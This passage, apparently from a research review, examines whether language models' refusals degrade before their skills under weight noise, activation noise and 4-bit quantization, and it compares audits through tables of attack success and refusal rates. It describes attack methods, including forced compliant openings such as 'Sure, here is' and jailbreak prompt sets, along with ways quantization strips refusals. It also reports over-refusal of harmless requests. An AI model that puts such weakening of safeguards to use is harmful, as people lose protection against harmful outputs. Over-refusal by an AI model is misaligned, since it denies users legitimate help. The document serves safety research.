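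On that scale, weight noise with σ = 2 removed about 22% of the skill. It removed 17% of the original refusals counted by the phrase search, and a smaller share of the non-harmful replies counted by either classifier. Skill also fell by a larger share than refusal at σ = 1 and σ = 1.5 under all three scoring rules. The weight-noise results for Llama therefore show that noise weakens refusal, but not that refusal is more fragile than skill.

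Activation noise gives the view more support. At α = 0.12, Llama had lost about 44% of its skill above the 31% floor, while the share of replies that Llama Guard did not flag had fallen by 59%. The scoring rule matters here too. The broken version of Qwen2 had an attack success rate of 100% by the phrase search, 72% by Llama Guard and 0% by the HarmBench classifier, so the first two rules can count garbled text as a successful attack. Under the HarmBench classifier, Llama's attack success rate at α = 0.12 was only 23.3%, slightly lower than at α = 0.10.

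The table also confirms that the two kinds of noise affect the model differently. Weight noise with σ = 2 and activation noise with α = 0.12 left Llama with similar perplexities, 20.8 and 22.3. But the activation noise reduced skill twice as much and raised the ASR by 54 points under Llama Guard, compared with 14 for the weight noise.

Qwen2 fits the view less well. It refused less reliably even before noise was added, with an ASR of about 30% under all three rules. Weight noise with σ = 1 lowered its skill by 3.4 points and changed the ASR by no more than 2 points. At σ = 2 the ASR rose by 8 points under Llama Guard but fell by 5 under the HarmBench classifier, perhaps because the model had become worse at writing harmful answers that worked. Activation noise with α = 0.10 lowered skill by 5 points and raised the ASR by less than 2 points under every rule.

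### Training against noise

If refusal is fragile because training stops at a point with unsafe neighbours, training that takes the neighbours into account should help. Liu and colleagues tried this with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to change the weights by evaluating perturbed copies of the model. The method draws a random direction v, measures the loss f (here, how badly the model does on safety examples) a small distance β away on both sides, and computes

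g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

It then moves the weights against g. The average of g over many random directions is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss of noisy copies of the model around θ. Ordinary training follows the gradient at θ itself, so it can settle at a point where the loss is low but nearby points have high loss.

To express the goal, Liu and colleagues define a robustness gap, the average loss of noisy copies minus the loss of the original:

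Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

where ρ sets the amount of noise. They prove that if ordinary training has fully converged, a single zeroth-order step reduces this gap on average, provided the step is small enough. The theorem does not say by how much. The permitted step also shrinks as the number of weights grows, so for a model with 8 billion weights the guaranteed improvement could be tiny.

In the experiment, they first gave each model 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then 10 zeroth-order steps. They applied the zeroth-order steps only to the layers where noise or rounding had done the most damage to safety. For Llama, the average of the three attack success rates changed as follows:

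| Perturbation | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 31.5% | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 20.7% | 10.3% | 8.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training, which also roughly halved the damage from weight noise, from a rise of about 12 points to about 6. This seems at odds with Shahani and colleagues' finding that more safety fine-tuning gives no extra protection. The two findings do agree under the heaviest activation noise (α = 0.12), where the average ASR rose by 37 points in the original model and 35 in the retrained one. Extra safety training seems to help against mild noise but not severe noise.

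The zeroth-order steps added little. Under weight noise, the perturbation they most resemble, they lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) by less than half a point. Even this gain is doubtful, because the paper gives one of the three rates as 15.6% in one place and 17.3% in another, and the gain disappears if the higher figure is correct. The gains under activation noise were larger, at about 2 points. Liu and colleagues also compared zeroth-order steps in all layers with 10 more steps of ordinary training, and the zeroth-order steps gave a lower average ASR under every perturbation.

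That version left all three rates exactly unchanged, both without noise and under weight noise with σ = 2, which suggests that the weights had hardly moved. Yet when the weights were rounded to 4 bits, the average ASR fell from 10.3% to 6.9%. A tiny change can make a weight near the midpoint between two levels round to the other one, so part of the gain may be due to chance differences in rounding errors.

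### Rounding did more damage than noise

The results for 4-bit weights in the original Llama model are the best evidence for the view in *Aligned but Fragile*. Perplexity allows a rough comparison between rounding and noise. Weight noise with σ = 1, 1.5 and 2 raised the logarithm of perplexity by 0.23, 0.52 and 0.92, almost exactly in proportion to σ². Rounding to 4 bits raised it by 0.087, about as much as noise with σ = 0.6 would.

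If the rounding error was around 9% of the weights, as for simple 4-bit rounding, the noise was about 15% at σ = 1 and about 30% at σ = 2. This helps to reconcile the results with the flat safety basin that Peng and colleagues found in the same model. At σ = 1, the phrase-search ASR had risen by only 3 points. That is equivalent to two or three of Peng and colleagues' 80 replies, which would be hard to see on a plot of the safety landscape.

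Rounding raised perplexity less than the weakest weight noise (σ = 1) did, but it raised the average ASR by 10 points, compared with 3 for the noise. It also removed about 11% of Llama's safe replies under each scoring rule but only about 7% of its skill above the 31% floor. So refusal failed before skill in Llama under rounding, although it had not under weight noise. Liu and colleagues found no such effect in Qwen2, where 4-bit weights lowered skill by 2 points and did not raise the ASR under any of the three rules.

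## The view that refusal fails first: evidence from quantized models

In the Llama model that Liu and colleagues tested, rounding the weights to 4 bits weakened refusal more than did weight noise that raised perplexity more. An audit of other quantized models found that refusal fell by up to 68 percentage points while text quality held up, but its comparison changed the software as well as the weights. Other audits found smaller drops in refusal, which varied with the model and the quantization method.

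### How the methods choose rounded values

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, moves each weight w to the closest level of a grid. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write it as

Q(w) = s · round((w − z) / s) + z

where s is the step between levels and z shifts the grid. The method considers only the weights.

GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, also use a small sample of text, the calibration data, and try to keep each layer's output on that text close to the original. If W is the layer's weight matrix and X holds the inputs that the sample text produces there, the aim is a small value of

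‖WX − Q(W)X‖²

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns not yet rounded to cancel part of the error. Suppose a layer has two weights of 0.4, weights can only be rounded to whole numbers, and the two inputs are always equal in the sample text. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0. GPTQ rounds one weight to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the other, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1.

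| Inputs | Original output | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in the sample text | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1), absent from the sample text | 0 | 0 | −1 |

GPTQ is much more accurate on the inputs it was designed around and less accurate on the others.

AWQ finds the inputs that are largest in the sample text. It multiplies the matching weights by a factor before rounding and divides those inputs by the same factor. If the factor is 2 and the grid stays the same, the rounding error of those weights affects the output half as much.

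GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It supports quantization formats from Q8_0 (about 8 bits per weight) down to Q2_K (between 2 and 3). Many of these formats give some parts of the model more bits than others. For example, Q4_K_M averages about 4.85 bits per weight because it stores some of the weights in 6 bits, according to *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026) from Banterhearts, a project that tests language models on consumer hardware.

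None of these methods is designed to preserve refusal. Banterhearts calibrated AWQ and GPTQ on 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The articles contain few requests for help with a crime and few refusals, so an error that appears only in such conversations barely affects the calibration objective. But the same is true of any skill that the sample text does not exercise, such as programming. The choice of calibration text might therefore put refusal at risk, but it doesn't explain why refusal would fail before those skills.

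### An audit of 51 model copies

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a quantized model that still writes well also still refuses. It covers 51 combinations of model and format, made up of 40 GGUF copies (including unrounded ones), five AWQ copies and six GPTQ copies. The six models come from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families and have 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights.

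Kadadekar measured quality with three scores. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words in a reply with those in a reference text, ROUGE-L measures how much the two texts share the same words in the same order, and a coherence score compares the meanings of sentences. The safety tests covered jailbreaks, truthfulness, social bias and refusal of AdvBench requests.

A copy counts as "hidden-danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. The point of comparison is the 16-bit model, or the 8-bit copy for the two largest models. Nine copies met this rule, and one came close:

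| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
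| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies are on the list. The other four also refused less. Refusal fell by 24.5 and 47.7 points in the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but their BERTScore also fell by 13 to 14 points, so a quality check would have caught them.

The three largest losses are all in models with fewer than 3 billion weights. Mistral-7B loses 12 to 16 points under AWQ and GPTQ. This fits the earlier finding that larger models have wider basins, and it means the headline figure of 68 points is a poor guide to how much larger models lose.

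The GGUF formats did much less damage. The next table gives the largest change in any model's refusal rate, in either direction, when a second language model (Gemma 3 12B) judged the replies:

| Format | Copies | Largest change in judged refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.82 |
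| GPTQ | 6 | 51.36 |

The size of the measured loss depends heavily on the scoring rule. The losses in the hidden-danger table come from a search for refusal phrases, which misses refusals in unusual words. For the GPTQ copy of Phi-2, the refusal rate was 3.2% by the search and 41.9% by the judge. Banterhearts, who report on the same 51 copies, give a judged rate of 70.0% for the original Phi-2, so the judged loss is 28 points instead of 55. For Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, it is 44 points instead of 68, and both losses are still serious. Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten copies in the table changed category.

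Phrase search can also make a mild format look worse than it is. At Q4_K_M, Llama-3.2-3B lost 10.0 points of refusal as measured by phrase search and 0.9 points of BERTScore. This is exactly at the hidden-danger threshold, although the audit does not list it. By the judge's scores, no model changed by more than 2.73 points at that format.

Kadadekar also tested whether quality and safety rise and fall together by correlating quality scores with safety scores across each model's copies. Each of the 36 pairs of scores was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others, so no quality score reliably tracks safety.

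This is weaker evidence that the relationship reverses between models, because unrelated scores would also produce a split in nearly every pair. If two scores were unrelated, the sign in each of the six models would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six would agree only 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3% of the time.

### Whether skill survived in the same copies

BERTScore does not measure skill. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8.5 points higher than the original on BERTScore and 27 points higher on ROUGE-L, but it also repeated itself much more. Rounding the weights is very unlikely to have made the model better.

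Kadadekar also ran MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, but did not tabulate the results. Banterhearts give them for five of the nine hidden-danger copies. All figures are percentages, before and after quantization, with refusal measured by phrase search:

| Copy | MMLU | ARC | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 31.2 → 43.5 | 44.0 → 45.5 | 93.6 → 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 31.2 → 33.3 | 44.0 → 37.0 | 93.6 → 25.5 |
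| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 54.7 → 63.5 | 70.5 → 70.0 | 76.4 → 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 54.7 → 53.0 | 70.5 → 66.5 | 76.4 → 55.5 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 38.9 → 54.4 | 8.0 → 71.0 | 58.6 → 3.2 |

At face value, these results strongly support the view that refusal fails first. The most believable result is for Llama-3.2-3B quantized with GPTQ. It lost 27% of its refusals, compared with 6% of its MMLU score and 9% of its ARC score, counting only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing.

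But some of the gains are too large to be real improvements in capability. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the original Phi-2's 8% on ARC, because guessing would earn about 25%. Rounding the weights also could not have added enough knowledge to raise the score by 63 points, so something must have changed in how the model responded. Banterhearts think the original model gave its answers in a form the scoring program could not read.

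The software is one possible explanation. The original models and the GGUF copies ran in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp, but the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in Transformers. Banterhearts acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the format from that of the software. Such programs can add different markers and standing instructions (a system prompt) to a request before the model processes it. Peng and colleagues found that removing the system prompt alone lowered one Mistral model's score on their safety measure by 53 points. If Ollama and Transformers presented the requests differently, the same weights could produce fewer refusals and more readable exam answers in one program than in the other.

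Measuring the refusals of an unrounded model running in Transformers would settle the matter, but the audit did not do this. The software may not matter if the input is identical. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, sent the same tokens to unrounded models in two programs and found no significant difference in harmful replies.

The two GGUF copies on the hidden-danger list avoid the problem, and their refusal fell by only 12 to 14 points. In Llama-3.2-1B, refusal fell by 14 points under the GGUF format with about 3.5 bits per weight, but by 62 under AWQ with about 4 bits. Much of this gap is more likely to have another cause, such as the software, than to come from AWQ being unusually harmful to refusal. In another audit, AWQ lowered safety by only a few points in models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and Kaya found no significant loss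 under AWQ or GPTQ when testing Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts.

Banterhearts suggest that GGUF protects refusal better, but their two reports give conflicting reasons. The report on quality attributes the advantage to the extra bits that GGUF gives to important weights. The companion report on safety, *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), suggests instead that GGUF helps by compressing all weights within a block alike.

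Kadadekar's practical conclusion holds despite these doubts. The quality scores did not show the drop in refusal rate, whatever caused it, so a developer who checks only quality could release a copy that refuses far less than the original. The AWQ and GPTQ copies provide much less support for the stronger claim that rounding removes refusal before skill.

### Four probes of the models' internals

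Kadadekar looked for signs of the damage inside 17 models: the six originals, the five AWQ copies and the six GPTQ copies. There were four probes:

- **Uncertainty about the first token.** Its change did not distinguish hidden-danger copies from the others (p = 0.606).
- **The refusal direction**, along which harmful and harmless requests separate inside the model. In every quantized copy, its cosine with the original direction stayed above 0.97, so rounding hardly turned it.
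- **Calibration**, or how the model's confidence changed. This had almost no correlation with changes in the wording of refusals (below 0.09 in size).
- **Rounding error in safety-associated neurons.** Kadadekar defined these as the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Their rounding error was 1.39 times that of the other neurons (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷).

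The 1.39-fold error is the only one of these results that suggests rounding affects refusal more than other behaviour. But the ratio did not differ detectably between hidden-danger copies and the rest (p = 0.979), so it does not explain why some copies lost their refusals and others kept them. Part of the ratio may also reflect weight size, since neurons with large differences in activity may tend to have larger weights, which usually get larger rounding errors.

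The wording of refusals was a better guide. Copies that refused less also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways (the correlation between the two changes was −0.78). Kadadekar combined four features of the wording into a warning score. The score flagged all ten copies in the hidden-danger table and left 23 of the 45 quantized copies unflagged.

Some of this success follows from how refusals are counted, because a phrase search finds fewer of them when a model stops using stock openings. Kadadekar also chose the features and thresholds on the same 45 copies, and warns that the score needs recalibrating before anyone uses it elsewhere.

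### Smaller losses that depend on the model and method

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The methods are AWQ; QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded; and QUIP# and AQLM, which round groups of weights together.

They selected 1,067 difficult questions from XSafety, an existing set of safety questions, and had a language model judge the replies. Its verdicts agreed with those of human raters 92% of the time. For skill, they used HotPotQA, whose questions require a model to combine facts from several passages. The table gives the percentage of safe replies and of correct answers:

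| Version | Llama, safe | Llama, correct | Mistral, safe | Mistral, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 68.4 | 84.8 | 71.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 67.2 | 83.1 | 70.8 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 65.5 | 76.4 | 51.9 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 66.6 | 79.5 | 69.8 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 67.9 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 68.6 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. An extended version of the audit covers 66 quantized variants, and according to Kaya's summary, no method was consistently the safest.

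These results compare safety and capability more fairly than BERTScore does. As a share of the original score, safety fell more than accuracy in six of the ten quantized copies, accuracy fell more in two, and the losses were about equal in the other two. Llama lost 9% of its safe replies and 3% of its correct answers when quantized to 4 bits with QUIP#. But Mistral lost only 10% of its safe replies and 28% of its correct answers when quantized with QUIK. Refusal therefore seems to fail first more often than not in this audit, but the gap is usually a few points and there are clear exceptions.

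The share of safe replies can fall because a model writes more gibberish, even if it writes no more harmful replies. Kharinaev and colleagues had five linguists rate replies from the original Llama and from the 2-bit QUIP# copy. The share of safe replies was 11.8 points lower for the copy. Unsafe replies accounted for 6.1 points of the drop and gibberish or repetition for 5.6, so about half of the apparent loss of safety was a loss of the ability to write coherently.

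The same problem affects other results at 2 bits. In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) tested GGUF copies on conversations that already contained the start of a compliant reply. According to Kaya, they found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. But capability also drops sharply in small models at 2 bits. In Banterhearts' data, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14 points of BERTScore at Q2_K. The concentration of failures in small models therefore does not show that refusal fails first.

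### Quantization combined with fine-tuning

Hong, Duan and colleagues drew attention to the safety of compressed models in 2024 with *Decoding Compressed Trust*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, extended this line of work to methods that fine-tune a model as part of quantizing it. Three of their four methods do so: AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. With ten harmless conversations as the assisting data, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave these results:

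| Version | ASR at 8 bits | ASR at 4 bits | MT-Bench at 4 bits | AlpacaEval at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 6.40 | 66.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 6.71 | 66.5 |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 6.40 | 63.9 |

The original model had an ASR of 0.3%, an MT-Bench score of 6.65 and an AlpacaEval score of 71.4. QLoRA reduced refusals by about 42%, but it reduced the MT-Bench score by only 4% and the AlpacaEval score by only 10%.

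The fine-tuning is more likely than the rounding to be the main cause of the high ASR. Even harmless training data can weaken refusal, and the ASR was almost as high at 8 bits as at 4, although rounding to 8 bits changes the weights far less. The choice of training data also affected the ASR much more than the number of bits did. When harmful examples replaced the harmless ones, the ASR of the 4-bit AQLM copy rose from 18.5% to 77.4%.

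AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it should be a cleaner test. The reported ASR of 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ copy comes from a test with altered sampling settings, under which the original model already had an ASR of 25.1%. Across six such settings, 4-bit AWQ raised the ASR by 4.5 to 17.3 points, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 6.65 to 6.51.

This apparent case of refusal failing first is difficult to attribute to rounding, because the effect hardly depends on the size of the rounding error. Even 8-bit AWQ raised the ASR by 3.4 to 15.9 points, nearly as much. The 8-bit result also conflicts with Kadadekar's audit, in which 8-bit GGUF copies changed judged refusal by at most 2.6 points.

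### Whether the loss is avoidable

If refusal suffers because quantization methods don't account for it, a method that does should preserve more of it at the same number of bits. Researchers have tried repairing the model after quantization, storing some weights more precisely, and changing the quantization objective.

*Q-resafe* is named after its repair method, which gives the same prompt to the original and quantized models and trains the quantized one to prefer the original's reply. The method updates only the weights that matter most for safety, by default the top 60%. It ranks weights by the absolute value of each weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss.

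For 4-bit Llama-2, the repair lowered the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8%, so a 4-bit model can refuse nearly as reliably as the original. But the repair also involves extra training, which raised the MT-Bench score to 7.1, above the original's 6.65, so its success does not show that better rounding alone would have preserved the refusals.

In a version without training, Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. The attack success rate was then within 1.3 points of the original model's under all six sampling settings, while the MT-Bench score was almost the same as the plain AWQ copy's (6.52 against 6.51). Refusal recovered but general usefulness did not, which suggests that errors in particular weights caused the loss of refusal. However, if this version kept the default 60% of weights at 16 bits, it averaged about 11 bits per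 weight, which gives up most of the memory saved by quantization.

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, also protect selected weights. They tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization consistently reduced it.

Wee and colleagues changed the objective without retraining the model or keeping any weights at higher precision. Their method builds on a way of transforming a layer before rounding:

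WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

The matrix T cancels out, so the unrounded layer computes the same output as before. But rounding WT produces different errors from rounding W, and a method can choose T to make those errors less harmful. Wee and colleagues choose it by minimizing

L = KL(aligned ‖ quantized) − α · KL(pretrained ‖ quantized)

where KL measures how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token are. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the safety-trained model. The second pushes it away from the model as it was before safety training, and α sets the strength of the push. Each term covers only 500 tokens, and the push uses those on which the safety-trained and pretrained models differ most.

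They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding weights alone. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, apart from perplexity, are accuracies in percent:

| Version | Perplexity | 11 standard tasks | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.23 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary objective | 8.29 | 65.3 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| New objective | 8.41 | 65.5 | 62.7 | 60.1 |

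The new objective recovered about half of the safety score that Llama-3.1-8B had lost, with almost no loss of skill. The safety gains were much smaller for the other two models in the main comparison (0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B), and both lost some task accuracy. Under the ordinary objective, Llama-3.1-8B lost about as many points on MMLU as on SafetyBench, so these results do not clearly show that safety fails first.

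A larger problem is that SafetyBench tests knowledge about safety through multiple-choice questions. Kharinaev and colleagues ran it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B edited to stop it refusing. That version scored 73.9%, the same as the original, even though its share of safe replies to open-ended questions had fallen from 93% to 63%. A model can therefore keep its SafetyBench score while losing its refusals. Wee and colleagues also measured the attack success rate on AdvBench for Qwen2-7B, and their method outperformed the alternatives they tested. That result is more relevant to refusal, but it covers only one model.

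Copies of the same model quantized to the same number of bits but with different objectives can differ in safety while performing about equally well on other tasks, so the number of bits does not determine how much refusal remains. In Kaya's matched perturbations, the changes in refusal also depended on the pattern of the rounding error and not only on its size.

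## The view that neither reliably fails first

If the effect of a rounding error depends on its pattern as well as its size, there may be no general answer to whether refusal fails before capability. On this third view, which one degrades more, and by how much, depends on the model and the specific change to its weights. Some changes weaken refusal without reducing capability, others damage capability first, and some make a model refuse more than before.

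### Surveys of many models

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits and varied the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks each next token. Six judge models scored about 322,000 replies. Rounding to 4 bits with AWQ left the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest refusals to begin with. Its ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

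Temperature had a larger effect on individual decisions. In vulnerable models, decision instability reached 53.0% at the highest temperature, even where the average ASR changed little. The combined damage from quantization and temperature was usually less than the sum of their separate effects.

AWQ also produced three of the nine hidden-danger copies in Kadadekar's audit, so the method alone does not determine whether refusal falls. But attack success rate measures only refusal, and determining which fails first also requires measuring capability.

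Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, measured both in eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. They compared each 16-bit model with its 4-bit NF4 copy on the 520 AdvBench requests and on HaluEval, which tests whether a model prefers a correct answer to a made-up one. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with an asterisk where a change is statistically significant:

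| Model | Harmful requests not refused | HaluEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | +4.0* | −1.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | +9.8* | +6.1* |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +18.5* | +9.7* |
| Gemma-3-1B | +6.2* | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −1.0 | −8.8* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.8 | −5.4* |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.4 | −2.8* |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −1.2 | +3.0* |

The SmolLM2 and Gemma models refused less without a significant loss on HaluEval, while the Qwen and Llama models lost accuracy but their refusals hardly changed. The third view predicts this pattern, although the HaluEval results are unreliable because scoring the same items another way turns SmolLM2-1.7B's gain into a loss of 13.6 points.

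The refusal results fit the view less well, because all four significant changes are towards less refusal. If increases and decreases were equally likely, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight. Three of the four models belong to one family, and SmolLM3-3B, the model that lost most in the study by Prasad and Pal, is from the next generation of that family. So the losses may be more typical of the SmolLM series than of small models in general.

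The direction of the effect can also change within one model. Quantizing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits raised the share of requests it failed to refuse by 18.5 percentage points, but quantizing it to 8 bits lowered that share by 10.2 points. The two methods differ in more than precision, because the 8-bit method rounds the activations as well as the weights.

In a much larger model, capability declined first. Ferrara (2026, *QuantiBias*) tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B that store between 16 and 1.13 bits per weight. Every quantized version refused 98% of plainly harmful requests. The score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, was stable down to about 2.8 bits per weight but fell from 95.2% to 87.7% in the smallest version.

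Simple rounding is unlikely to have produced that smallest version. Reducing Gaussian weights to their signs and a shared magnitude gives a relative error of √(1 − 2/π), or about 60%, and Peng and colleagues found that noise above 50% broke their models completely. The makers of the one-bit version probably trained it to work at that precision, which could have protected its refusals as well.

### Opposite shifts at 4 bits

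Surveys can differ because of their prompts, judges and software as well as their models. Kaya used the same prompts, judges and software for three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them. The default 4-bit copies used plain rounding to an evenly spaced grid in groups of 64 weights. The median relative error of a weight matrix was 9.4% in Qwen2.5-3B and 9.3% in Llama-3.2-3B, close to the 9% expected for Gaussian weights.

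There were two tests:

- **Forced start.** The models received 562 harmful requests together with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which they had to continue. Refusal is weakest in this situation, so any damage should be easiest to detect there.
- **Free start.** The models received 400 jailbreak prompts and opened their own replies.

A larger language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The original and the copy received the same prompts, and both always chose the most probable next token.

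The 8-bit copies served as a null, a comparison in which nothing important should happen. In the forced start, they changed the judged label of 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes nearly cancelled and the rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 points. A changed label on a few prompts is therefore not evidence of damage, and the quantity to look at is the shift in the overall rate. The 4-bit copies gave these shifts, in percentage points, where a positive number means more compliance:

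| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes are significant after correction for the number of tests. The +6.2 is from Qwen2.5-3B, which, when given a compliant opening, produced harmful continuations for 18.0% of requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. On 68 requests only the 4-bit copy produced a harmful continuation, and on 33 only the original did. If rounding had no overall effect, those 101 requests should have split about evenly.

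Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which reply came from which copy. Based on these labels, the estimated shift for Qwen2.5-3B is +19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide because Kaya labelled only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found neither reply harmful, so each of those 25 counts for almost 16 requests and can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The labels support the sign of the shift but leave its size uncertain, and they all come from one person.

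Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Of the prompts on which the two versions differed, the 16-bit original complied with 54 and the 4-bit copy with 13. The drop at 4 bits was 7.2 points with a second classifier, Llama Guard, and 5.0 points on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests. The 8-bit copy differed from the original by 1.3 points.

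The Qwen3-4B results show how a small audit can mislead. On a preliminary set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the model's 4-bit copy complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant. Llama's drop also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but remained clear.

The shifts also depended on the test. When Kaya opened every reply to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", Llama's drop almost disappeared (−1.3 points), so the drop depends on the model generating its own opening. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift on those prompts with or without the added opening. An audit that used only one of the two tests would have found a problem in only one of the models.

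### Lost skill and better judgement

Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B had the largest change in compliance with jailbreaks but the smallest general damage from rounding. This seems to count against the simple explanation that refusal weakens because rounding makes a model worse at everything. Kaya measured general damage by the probability that each rounded copy assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. At 4 bits, perplexity on those replies rose by about 15% for Qwen2.5-3B and 4% for Llama.

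The comparison between formats also suggests that general damage, at least as measured by perplexity, does not predict the change in refusal. MXFP4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels, raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30%, twice as much as the default format did, but the rate of harmful continuations barely changed, falling by 0.7 points.

Perplexity is a limited measure of capability, and here it favours the original model because it uses that model's own replies. Kaya ran no mathematics, programming or knowledge tests. The study can therefore show that refusal may increase or decrease, but not whether Qwen2.5-3B would have lost an ability such as programming before its refusals weakened.

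Llama's lower compliance might look like an improvement in safety. If the copy had become better at recognizing harm, it would refuse more harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones. Kaya checked this with 250 plain safe requests from XSTest, some of which sound alarming, and 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The table gives the percentage that each model refused, fully or partly, at 16 bits and then at 4 bits:

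| Model | Plain safe requests | Harmless requests in jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 → 19.6 | 8.6 → 7.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2 → 16.8 | 9.5 → 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6 → 18.8 | 21.0 → 12.4 |

Llama refused more of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in that style. The evidence for this is moderate, because the 5.7-point increase comes from an unplanned test with an uncorrected p-value of 0.017.

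Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the same kind of request fell instead, by 8.6 points. For someone who uses these models for ordinary work, Qwen's change is an improvement and Llama's is a loss. A single "safety" score would hide this, because Llama's extra refusals of jailbreaks would raise it.

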